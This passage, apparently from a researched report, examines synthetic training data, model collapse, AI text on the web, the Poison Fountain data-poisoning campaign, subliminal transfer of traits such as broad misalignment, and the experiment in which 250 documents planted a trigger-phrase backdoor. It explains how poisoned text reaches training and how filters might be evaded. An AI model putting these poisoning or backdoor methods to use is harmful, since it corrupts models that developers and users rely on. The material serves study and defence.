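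In a test on news summaries, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 38,000 articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise 307,000 articles. They trained a new model on the eighth of these summaries that shared the most words with the human-written versions. This model beat one trained on all 307,000 human summaries, but the researchers also scored the models by word overlap, which favours a model trained on summaries selected that way.

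Selecting the summaries to which Llama 2 assigned the highest probability also improved on the original model. But selecting with Llama 3 worked about as well as selecting at random, even though Llama 3 writes better summaries. Feng and colleagues suggest that selection with Llama 2 favors examples that are easy to learn from, and that Llama 3's ratings are a poorer match for Llama 2's output. A stronger model is not always a better checker. Developers can estimate φ and ψ on a sample before they pay for any training.

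### Answers the model cannot find by itself

A model trained only on its own correct answers gets no examples for the questions it always gets wrong. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) studies a procedure that addresses this problem. In each round, the model answers every question several times, and a checker keeps a right answer if there is one. The developer sends the remaining questions to an outside source, such as human annotators, and adds those answers without checking them. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

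The outside answers can be mostly wrong. The proof requires only that at least a fixed share β of them, greater than zero, is right in every round. If the developer gives these answers a suitably small weight, the model will very probably answer all but a share ε of the questions correctly after

T ≥ (ln(2/ε) + 2) / β + 1

rounds. If 10% of the outside answers are right, 74 rounds are enough for 99% accuracy. If only 1% are right, 731 rounds are enough.

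The guarantee assumes that the checker never misjudges the model's own answers and that the model can memorise its training data perfectly. It covers only the questions in the training set. Amin and colleagues therefore also tested the procedure on new questions, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The table gives the share of test questions the model answered correctly.

| Further training | School maths problems | Short Python programs |
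|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Its own answers, unchecked, five rounds | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Its own right answers only, five rounds | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Its own right answers plus outside answers, five rounds | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9% | 25.8% |

Training on its own unchecked output made the model worse on both tests, as in the closed-loop experiments. On maths, training on its own correct answers helped as much as training on solutions written by people. The programming results are less certain because there were only 374 problems to train on.

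The "outside" answers came from another copy of Gemma 2, and the researchers used an answer key to pick out the correct ones. The new information therefore came from the key, which contains far less text than a full set of human solutions.

In the same experiment, filtering alone made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but taught it to solve hardly any new ones. On the programming problems in the training set, filtering raised the share that the model solved at the first attempt from 23% to 63%, while the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 70%. Adding outside answers raised this second share to 84%, and training on unchecked output cut it to 40%.

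### A training corpus generated from Wikipedia

Developers can also control the source material their generator works from. In *It's All Training* (2026), the AI company PleIAs and researchers at several European universities describe SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens that they generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Most are on a list of about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's volunteers consider the most important. The others cover law, medicine and chemistry. The researchers also used smaller sources, such as cookery pages from Wikibooks.

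They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, write about 133 million tokens of examples, then used these to fine-tune helper models based on the smaller Gemma 3. One helper turned each passage of source text into many different questions. Another took a question, its source passage and a related passage, and wrote an answer with its reasoning. One question in five called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer every question.

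The researchers trained four models from scratch on this material. The smallest has 56 million parameters, and the largest has 13 billion but uses about 1 billion at a time. None needed a separate fine-tuning stage to follow instructions.

To compare SYNTH with human text from the web, the researchers trained three 600-million-parameter models with the same design and number of training steps.

| Training data | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 tests with open questions |
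|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDF files from the web | 25.1% | 13.5% |

The other two models received extra fine-tuning because without it they gave no valid multiple-choice answers. They still scored only about 25%, the score expected from guessing. They are therefore weak baselines, and neither was trained on the broad mixture of web pages that developers normally use. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which is about the same size as the SYNTH models and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, scored 4.7 points higher than they did on the multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points higher on the open questions.

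SYNTH also takes more processor time than the table suggests. Including its share of the time spent generating the data, the SYNTH model took about 2,400 hours, compared with about 1,000 for each of the others. The dataset's makers ran these comparisons themselves.

The models' main weakness is broad knowledge. The researchers asked the largest one about 500 subjects from the source articles and 600 from Wikipedia articles outside the collection. It declined to answer 20% of the time on the first group and 67% on the second. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims were correct on the first group and 62% on the second. OLMoE, a web-trained model that also uses about 1 billion parameters at a time, declined only 7% of the time on the second group, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct.

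SYNTH is not a closed loop, because its factual answers rest on articles that people wrote, a stronger model taught the helpers, and the process ran only once. The results show that a model can learn well from almost entirely synthetic data, but not what would happen if later models learned only from that model's output.

A developer who works this way can inspect 58,698 articles much more closely than a billion web pages, which gives an attacker fewer opportunities to poison the data. But a model with little knowledge outside those articles can't replace one trained on the web, so developers of general-purpose models still have reason to crawl it.

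The researchers chose their sources carefully partly because junk can crowd out useful facts. They cite a controlled experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a model's capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20 when junk made up seven-eighths of the data. The result suggests that flooding the web with nonsense could harm models, but the experiment used far more junk than useful data.

### What developers disclose about their own models

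Many developers now use synthetic data in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. A common method is to have a model rephrase existing documents. *It's All Training* cites 2025 technical reports from MiniMax and NVIDIA, and 2026 reports from Arcee and the Kimi team, as examples of major releases that rely on it. Developers also add worked reasoning from strong models to their pretraining data.

According to the same paper, the leading laboratories have not made any of their internal datasets of this kind public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a leading model's ability comes from synthetic data, or how strictly its developer selected that data.

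Lin and colleagues continued training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a trillion tokens of study material generated from Wikipedia. The resulting model recalled facts better than much larger models. A trillion tokens is close to what an attacker would need to supply a tenth of a large web corpus, but in this case the developers fed the text to the model themselves.

Microsoft's results were more mixed. It trained Phi-1.5 mostly on synthetic textbooks, and the model matched the scores of much larger ones, but Microsoft brought back selected web pages for later Phi models. *It's All Training* attributes this return to the narrow range of writing that a single format produces.

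### When selection pushes a model in one direction

Many image generators offer several versions of a picture, and users keep the one they like best. Their choice reflects taste, unlike a test that a program either passes or fails. The dataset JourneyDB, for example, consists of pictures that users of the image generator Midjourney chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when each new model trains on pictures chosen this way.

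Let r(x) measure how much people like picture x. If they choose from a large number of pictures, with a chance proportional to exp(r(x)), the next model produces x with probability

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / (the average of exp(r) over the current model's output)

Suppose a model draws equal numbers of cats and dogs, and people who see one of each choose the cat 52.5% of the time. This corresponds to a difference of 0.1 in r, so each round multiplies the ratio of cats to dogs by exp(0.1), or about 1.105. After 10 rounds, 73% of the pictures show cats, and after 50 rounds, more than 99% do.

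Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without real data, the average score rises towards the highest score the first model could reach, and differences in score disappear. The only variety left is among outputs that people like equally well. The loop does give people what they choose, and the first few rounds may well improve the pictures.

Mixing in real data limits the drift. If half of each round's training pictures are real, and the real ones are split evenly between cats and dogs, the share of cats settles at about 52.5%. If only a tenth are real, it settles at about 69%.

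*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The model generated more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest preference score. The study also simulated attackers who interfered with the choice of pictures. Adding real data moved the model's output back towards the real pictures, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack.

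If a developer uses public ratings to select training data, a coordinated group could also influence the model by rating bad outputs highly, which takes less effort than writing convincing documents. The developer could respond by ignoring suspicious accounts or paying its own raters.

Even a checker with a right answer to test against can consistently miss a particular kind of error. In the first example, suppose that ten of the 700 wrong answers share a fault that the checker never detects. They make up 1% of the answers before filtering and about 3% afterwards, because the checker removes most of the other wrong answers. If the next model repeats the fault at this higher rate, the next round of filtering can raise the rate further.

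### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Checking each output may also miss a trait that no single output reveals. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and the student began to prefer owls too. The version published in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same effect for broad misalignment, a general tendency to behave harmfully. Students picked up the trait even after the researchers had filtered out references to it.

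In the original experiments, this effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Training shifts the student's weights to make the teacher's numbers, which would mean nothing to a human reader, more probable. If the two models began with the same weights, that shift may also give the student the teacher's other traits. According to a Nature Asia summary, the mechanism is still unclear, and the researchers chose simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees.

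Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. A setting called the rank controls how many weights LoRA adds.

They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before fine-tuning, 9% of Qwen's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. After fine-tuning with LoRA, 50% did at rank 32, but only 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the model's weights instead of using LoRA. The effect also depended on the standard instruction that had come before every training example. Without that instruction, the rank-32 model mentioned wolves only 13% of the time.

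Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1 and call subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on behaviour. They couldn't test whether the same explanation holds for OpenAI's models, which provided much of the original evidence, because OpenAI doesn't publish details of how its fine-tuning service works.

Researchers also disagree about whether teacher and student models must start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, and points to earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models' starting weights, training text, size and design, and reports that teacher and student don't need to share any of these. Some of its tests gave the student the teacher's probabilities for each token, which published text doesn't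 include.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Xie and Hu passed such traits down chains of models and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can also acquire a trait related to the teacher's, so a developer who tests only for the original trait may miss the change. Developers who train new models on their own models' output therefore need to test the new model's behavior as well as check the data.

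An outsider would find it hard to exploit this. In the setting with the strongest evidence, an attacker would need a copy of the developer's base model and a way to supply thousands of its outputs as fine-tuning data. Anyone can download an open model, but putting a few pages on the web would not replace a company's fine-tuning set. Xie and Hu point out that the student doesn't have to become less capable, so an attacker who succeeded might change a model's preferences without making it less useful.

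## Whether planted or machine-made text reaches training

Much of a model's pretraining data comes from the open web, so outsiders have a better chance of reaching it than the fine-tuning data. People have posted large amounts of machine-made text on the web since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Few of them mean any harm, but the result resembles the mass of such text that opponents of AI hope for.

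### How much of the web is machine-made

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on English-language pages from Common Crawl. In a sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, more than a third did. In 2026 the share was about 9% on .com addresses, 5% on .org and 1% on .edu and .gov.

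Other estimates are higher. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues sampled new websites from the Internet Archive monthly for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026). Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) describes the company Graphite's analysis of articles. The highest estimate is in Law's *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (2025), published by Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools.

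| Estimate | Pages studied | What counts as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 pages crawled in July 2026, old and new | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, up to May 2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite, reported by Axios | 65,000 web addresses from 2020 to 2025 | AI-generated articles | About half since November 2024 |
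| Law | 900,000 new pages from April 2025, one per site | Any AI text at all | 74% |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Law classed only 2.5% of pages as "pure AI", but between 28% and 39% were more than two-fifths AI text, depending on whether the published breakdown covers all the pages or only the mixed ones. That range is close to the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found.

A developer who downloads a whole crawl gets old pages as well as new ones, so the 10% figure applies. For text about recent events, the figure is closer to a third. Both are far below the 90% that, according to Axios, a 2022 Europol report predicted for 2026.

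The figure for recent pages is the less reliable of the two. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code. The estimate is therefore based on at most 1,500 pages, and dated pages may not be typical of the rest.

### How far to trust the detectors

The detector that Bestvater and colleagues used also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when hardly any AI text existed. At that rate, false alarms would account for only about one percentage point of the 10%.

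The detector is much less reliable on single pages. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of the pages through a second, commercial detector, and the two agreed on 96% of them. But because most pages are plainly human, two detectors would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61, where 1 would be perfect. If both detectors flagged about the same number of pages, these two figures imply that each flagged about 5% and that more than a third of the pages flagged by one were not flagged by the other. Errors like these can cancel out in a national statistic, but a developer who filters page by page will still keep or discard some pages wrongly.

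Dolezal and colleagues tested four detectors before choosing one. On passages of 11 to 50 words, one of them, Binoculars, wrongly flagged 18% of human texts. The detector they chose, made by the company Pangram, made no mistakes on passages longer than 50 words. But the test used only 20 human and 20 machine-made texts at each length, too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. Pangram's detector also missed the output of two older OpenAI models that had not been trained to act as chatbots. An attacker might avoid detection by using a model of that kind.

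Pangram also made the detector used in the Pew study, so the similar results don't confirm each other as strongly as they seem to. Law gives no error rate for Ahrefs' own detector.

The effect on future models depends on how machine-made text differs from human text as well as on how much there is. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant rise in false statements or sameness of style as the AI share grew. If developers keep the old data when they train new models, a shared lean towards cheerful, average content is a more lasting problem than scattered errors, because the old data slows a steady drift but does not limit how far it goes.

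### Whether models have declined

Models have become more capable while the share of AI text on the web has risen. In January 2026, a commenter in a Hacker News discussion of atomic128's *Poison Fountain* dismissed model collapse as an idea that "assumes zero agency on the part of the researchers". They pointed to Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, then among the newest models, as large improvements on their predecessors. Developers have since released stronger models.

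This counts against the prediction that a web with this much AI text would quickly ruin the next generation of models. It doesn't show that the text is harmless, because developers were also using more computing power and better training methods over the same years. If those changes had raised a model's test score by ten points and synthetic text had lowered it by two, the score would still have risen by eight. To measure the loss, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the machine-made pages and one without, and a leading company has little reason to pay for that and publish the result.

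Much of the recent progress also comes from later stages of training, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to have little effect on those stages, because the stages mostly use newly generated data. One commenter in the Hacker News thread claimed that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same base model as the much older GPT-4o. Others traced the claim to an industry analyst, and at least one doubted it. If companies do reuse base models for that long, a new release may provide no evidence about the newest web text. General tests can also miss a loss of obscure facts.

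### Getting collected

Crawlers will collect almost any amount of planted text. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website for a fictitious company, with practically endless pages and no limits on bots. The site served a billion requests in five months, for about 969 million different URLs. The five busiest bots made more than three-quarters of the requests.

| Crawler | Requests |
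|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen | 248 million |
| OpenAI GPTBot | 151 million |
| Tencent | 97 million |
| Anthropic ClaudeBot | 63 million |
| Amazonbot | 42 million |
| Meta ExternalAgent | 33 million |

GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training data, made almost 900 times as many requests as OpenAI's search crawler, so most of this traffic was not for looking up answers to users' questions. Companies are at least still downloading the open web, although a commenter in the Hacker News thread had heard that they no longer train on it because it is too toxic.

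Silvers can't tell from the server's logs what happened to the pages after crawlers downloaded them. Crawling is cheap enough that a company may download pages first and decide later which to keep.

Some poisoners deliberately limit who collects their material. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for the web forum software Discourse, adds hidden links to poisoned pages. By default, it also lists those pages as off limits in robots.txt, the site's instructions for crawlers. This is fair to companies whose crawlers follow robots.txt, but it also means that any company can avoid the poison by following it.

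According to LWN, Common Crawl collects the web once and makes the result available to many users, so website owners do not have to serve every crawler separately. One planted page in this shared archive could therefore reach several developers.

### Surviving the filters

Silvers' pages show how a huge number of pages can contain very little distinct text. The server built each page from lists of ready-made content, using the page's address to choose the pieces. Suppose a site like this has 1,000 stock paragraphs of 100 tokens and puts ten of them on each page. Two random pages would usually share no paragraphs, so a developer who compared whole pages might keep them all. But across 100 million pages, each paragraph would appear about a million times. A developer who removed repeated paragraphs would be left with 1,000 paragraphs, or 100,000 tokens.

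Random babble of the kind Nepenthes produces avoids this problem because it hardly ever repeats itself, but it still has to pass the quality filter. A common filter uses a small language model to measure how predictable a text is and discards text that is too improbable. Neighboring words in the babble fit together, but longer stretches make no sense, so a reasonably good model should assign it a low probability.

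Fluent AI text is unusually predictable to language models, including ones that didn't write it, so a filter that favors predictable text may score it above an eccentric human essay. Ordinary quality filters may therefore keep out the nonsense that activists write on purpose but let in the kind of machine-made text that millions of people publish every day.

Developers of leading models don't publish how much text they remove at each stage. Search engines offer a rough comparison because they have to reject junk on a similar scale. Ahrefs' *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* reports that Google had indexed 49% of pages with little AI text and 40% of pages with a very high share. Google thus left out more than half the pages in both groups, and the share of AI text made only a modest difference. Search engines and AI developers select pages for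 different purposes, so these percentages don't carry over to training data.

After filtering, the developer decides how much to use each source. Planted web pages can't get into a licensed newspaper archive, a collection of scanned books or a crawl from before 2022. If sources like these supplied 60% of the training text, an attacker who managed to fill a tenth of the remainder would control 4% of the total. A developer can reduce that share further by sampling the open web less often, but this leaves the model with less information about recent events.

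The reductions from these steps multiply. GPTBot requested 151 million pages from Silvers' site. If, purely for illustration, one in a hundred survived the removal of duplicates and one in ten of those passed the quality filter, 151,000 pages would remain. At 1,000 tokens a page, that is about 150 million tokens, or 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

### Filters for synthetic text

A developer might also try to remove machine-made text as such. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose to score whole collections instead of single pages, so that errors on individual pages average out. Their program measures how varied the vocabulary is, how sharply word sequences drop off from common to rare, and how far three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Machine-made text tends to have a narrower vocabulary and fewer rare phrases, and the models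 tend to disagree about it less. The score is

s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f is the set of three measurements, μ is their average in text from before AI writing became common, and Σ describes how much they normally vary, separately and together. The score is a text's distance from ordinary human text, in units of normal variation.

The tests were tiny. The score ranked collections by their share of junk almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect). But the junk was repetitive sentences written by hand, and the vocabulary measure alone did better, at 0.97. On real output from four small models, a machine-made document scored higher than a human one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Each model's test used only 12 documents of each kind.

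False alarms depended heavily on how the researchers set the threshold. They aimed to flag 5% of clean documents. A simple method that set the threshold from only 15 documents per subject flagged 21% of the clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical documents. A more careful method that used a separate set of 100 documents flagged between 4% and 7% in every subject. The researchers had used templates to generate all of these "human" documents except the computer code, so real legal or medical writing could give different results.

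Even a filter with such errors would remove most machine-made text collected by accident. Suppose 100 pages out of 1,000 are machine-made, and a filter catches 90 of them while wrongly discarding 5% of the human pages. The developer loses 45 human pages, and the machine-made share drops from 10% to about 1.2%. In the regression model of Dohmatob and colleagues, where the lasting error depends on the square of the share, that would cut the error by a factor of about 75. This assumes that the machine-made pages the filter misses are no worse than those it catches.

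Myakala and colleagues also tried filtering a collection of 37 documents, of which about 70% were junk and eight each contained an invented fact. They removed the highest-scoring documents and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. Removing three-quarters of the collection eliminated all or nearly all the junk, but also two or three of the documents with facts, and the model answered fewer questions about the facts. The junk had done no visible harm, since the model learned seven or all eight facts from the unfiltered collection.

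The computing required is a more serious obstacle for small developers than for large ones. The less demanding version of the method took 1,385 to 2,653 processor hours per billion tokens. At that rate, a 15-trillion-token corpus would need 21 to 40 million hours, or roughly one to two and a half weeks on 100,000 processor cores. The researchers used no graphics processors and handled one document at a time, so a company with better equipment could probably do it much faster.

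The method assumes that nobody is trying to evade detection. An attacker who knew about the three measurements could add unusual words and phrases until the text scored as human.

### Wasting a crawler's time

Many crawler traps are meant mainly to protect a website or make crawling more expensive, which they can do without affecting any model. According to the instructions for one such trap, Nepenthes, quoted by 404 Media, it can be used defensively to hide a site's real pages or offensively to use up a crawler's resources.

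Wasting a crawler's time can conflict with poisoning a model. Nepenthes loads its pages very slowly to keep crawlers busy, so each crawler collects little text. A trap designed to poison models should instead deliver as much text as possible, as Silvers' server did. That server peaked at about 1,500 requests a second and ran on donated computing power and bandwidth.

Website owners who pay their own bills soon notice the cost of feeding garbage to crawlers. One owner, writing at vulpinecitrus.info, used a program called Iocaine to do this and keep crawlers away from the real site. It protected the rest of the site at first, but the crawlers kept requesting more garbage until producing it took up the server's entire processor. The owner concluded that they would eventually have to block some of the traffic instead.

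Large companies that deliver web pages for others can run such traps more cheaply. In March 2025, Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which leads unwanted crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages. Its competitor Fastly promotes a similar approach, honeypotting, which Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* explains to publishers. Honeypotting can mean slowing bots down, making them solve small computing tasks before they get a page, trapping them in a maze, or feeding them convincing nonsense.

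Simon Wistow, a co-founder of Fastly, told Digiday that the main purpose of honeypots is to make scraping unprofitable for the many smaller operators that now do it almost for free. A start-up that spent all its funding on a single crawl would go out of business, but leading AI companies are less likely to be ruined this way. Wistow also denied that honeypots spread misinformation, since they serve meaningless text rather than political stories. He said that some large online shops had had initial success, but didn't name them or give figures.

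Wistow admits that a maze costs more than blocking a bot, and imagines a publisher discovering after five days that a bot has crawled 20 million pages. Frederick Jahn, co-founder of the company Centennal, calls honeypotting a gimmick. The most heavily disguised crawlers often never enter the maze, because the site misidentifies them as human visitors. In Silvers' logs, for example, Alibaba's crawler presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser that had arrived from a Google search.

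### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain openly targets the models themselves. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the project gives website owners links that they can hide in their pages to lead crawlers to a stream of computer code with logic errors. The Register reported on the project on 11 January 2026, shortly after its launch, citing a source who claimed that its members worked for major American AI companies. The source argued that regulation could no longer stop a technology that had spread worldwide and that "what's left is weapons".

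The amount of text is no great obstacle. Take a corpus of 15 trillion tokens and a share of 0.1%, the figure that appears in warnings about strong model collapse:

15,000,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 15,000,000,000 tokens

At about four characters per token and one byte per character, 15 billion tokens take up 60 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary memory card. At 1,000 tokens a page, they would fill 15 million pages. GPTBot alone requested ten times that many pages from Silvers' site. Generating the text with a small language model would cost $1,500 at, say, ten cents per million tokens.

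A blog post shared on bubbles.town reports second-hand that the campaign aims to serve a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. A terabyte is about 250 billion tokens, so at that rate the campaign would send out 60 gigabytes in under an hour and a half and the equivalent of the whole corpus in 60 days. That much traffic is realistic, since the peak rate on Silvers' server would have amounted to 16 terabytes before compression if it had lasted all day.

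But the target counts everything crawlers download, including repeat downloads of the same page. The project's website asks supporters to help by "caching and retransmitting this poisoned training data", and a cached page is an exact copy. If 1,000 volunteers pass on the same file, a developer who removes duplicates keeps one. To reach 0.1% of the corpus, the campaign needs 15 billion tokens of non-duplicate text that looks worth keeping and still teaches the model something wrong.

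### What the poison looks like

A commenter in the thread started by atomic128 posted a sample from the fountain, a short program that calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite. The program seems professional at first glance, but it gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres instead of about 6,371 and subtracts the satellite's altitude where it should add it. The commenter used it to argue that such errors are hard to detect without looking up the facts.

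Running the code would reveal them at once. With these numbers, the program must calculate the arcsine of 7,381 / 6,829, or about 1.08. No angle has a sine greater than 1, so the program stops with an error the first time the function is called. A developer who runs code before training on it would throw the sample out. But many programs on the web can't run by themselves, and a subtler mistake could produce a believable wrong answer.

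The fountain apparently uses a language model to write different code each time, which makes the poison harder to recognise than other commenters first thought. They had expected a simple search pattern to remove it. The variation probably also weakens the poison. One commenter contrasted the fountain with the study that inspired it, in which about 250 documents were enough because they all contained the same hidden trigger, whereas the fountain's errors have no common target. If one file gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres and another as 5,902, neither error reinforces the other, while thousands of correct files give the right value.

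### Critics and supporters

Several critics argue that a public source of poison helps developers defend themselves, because they can download as much of it as they like and use it to train a filter. In another Hacker News thread, speckx's *AI Resistance* (2026), one commenter generalized this, arguing that anyone who can apply a change to clean text can also produce examples for training a detector of that change. Others objected that some changes are easy to make but practically impossible to learn to detect, as encryption shows. Poisoning is less favourable to the attacker than encryption, though, because poison has to change what a model learns, and a developer can tolerate losing some good text when filtering it out.

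A better reply in the same thread argues that a developer may know how to remove a falsehood but have little incentive to do so if it affects only a subject such as speedrunning the video game *Dark Souls*. Small communities could then keep their knowledge out of chatbots by publishing false versions of it. Another commenter compared the contest to email spam, which companies held back only as long as they kept paying to fight it. Both arguments make narrow, obscure damage more plausible than the general decline that Poison Fountain wants.

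Some supporters of poisoning would be satisfied if it only delayed AI. One wrote that every period in which AI is worse leaves more time to stop it by other means. Another commenter expected poisoning to make selecting data more expensive, which would matter most for companies that need fresh text. The added cost could also help the largest companies compete against newcomers.

TechRadar objects that more false information would worsen the faults people already complain about in AI. Volunteers also take a risk, because a website that automatically passes on whatever the fountain sends could publish material that its owner would never have chosen to host.

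No one seems to have published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on any model. The thread started by speckx included a small, accidental test of a similar idea. A few years earlier, Hacker News users had invented a game called Qwitzatteracht and written comments about it, hoping that future models would treat it as real. In April 2026 one of them asked ChatGPT about the name, and it answered that the user was probably thinking of the Kwisatz Haderach, a figure in the novel *Dune*. The comments may never have entered the training data, or there may have been too few to affect the model.

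## What a small number of poisoned documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models write gibberish after one particular phrase, though the models worked normally the rest of the time. The finding surprised many researchers, but it is narrower than the claim, sometimes made by supporters of data poisoning, that 250 documents are enough to poison a model of any size.

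### The 250-document experiment

The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every version three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

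The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce random text whenever its input contained a rare trigger phrase. The researchers tested this by giving each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. The text was noticeably garbled once perplexity rose by 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 for every size of model by the end of training, but no model learned the backdoor from 100. With 500, models of all sizes began to break down at about the same stage, after seeing between 125 and 275 of the poisoned documents.

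The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the total amount of poison was small:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The share in the second line is for the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. The share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, yet the attack worked about as well.

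### Why the number matters more than the share

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, attacks get harder as corpora grow. A share of 0.1% is 260 million tokens of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data and 15 billion tokens of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

Clean text does little to dilute the effect of a rare trigger, because almost none of it contains the trigger. The simplest kind of language model only counts what follows each piece of text. If the trigger appears in 250 documents and gibberish follows it every time, this model gives gibberish a probability of 250/250, or 100%, after the trigger. Adding a trillion tokens of clean text doesn't change that probability if none of the new text contains the trigger.

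Overturning a common fact, however, depends on the poisoned share of the documents about it, so an attacker has to add more poisoned documents as the clean data grows. Suppose 250 documents give the capital of Australia as Sydney and 100,000 give it as Canberra. In the counting model, the probability of Sydney is 250/100,250, or about 0.25%. If the corpus becomes ten times larger and the attacker adds nothing, this falls to about 0.025%.

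Neural networks need to see an example several times before they learn it, which may be why 100 documents were too few. Training on unrelated text can also make them forget what they have learned. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may make up for the extra clean text they are trained on by learning from fewer examples. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers kept model size the same and varied the amount of clean data fourfold, the number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome.

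They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text to learn a backdoor. Their evidence comes from Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from a published halfway version and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and success again depended mainly on how many the model had seen. But when they packed many poisoned examples into the same update, the model needed more of them in total.

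Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an attacker who faces 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only about five more poisoned ones. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is not a safe guide to much larger datasets.

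The pretraining result may not extend to much larger datasets either. The researchers used at most 40 tokens per parameter for the models they trained from scratch. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens uses almost 1,900. In the largest run, a poisoned document appeared about once in every billion tokens. With 250 documents in 15 trillion tokens, one would appear every 60 billion, and the model would have far more time to forget each of them. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear how far the trend will hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

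### Why general ability survives

The researchers tried to leave the model's normal behaviour intact, because a backdoor is more useful to an attacker if nobody notices it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents make a model less capable.

They checked this with a version of Pythia trained on about 5,000 poisoned examples, followed by some clean text. Its scores on eight standard tests of language and reasoning were within one percentage point of the clean model's. Four were slightly higher, three were slightly lower and one was the same.

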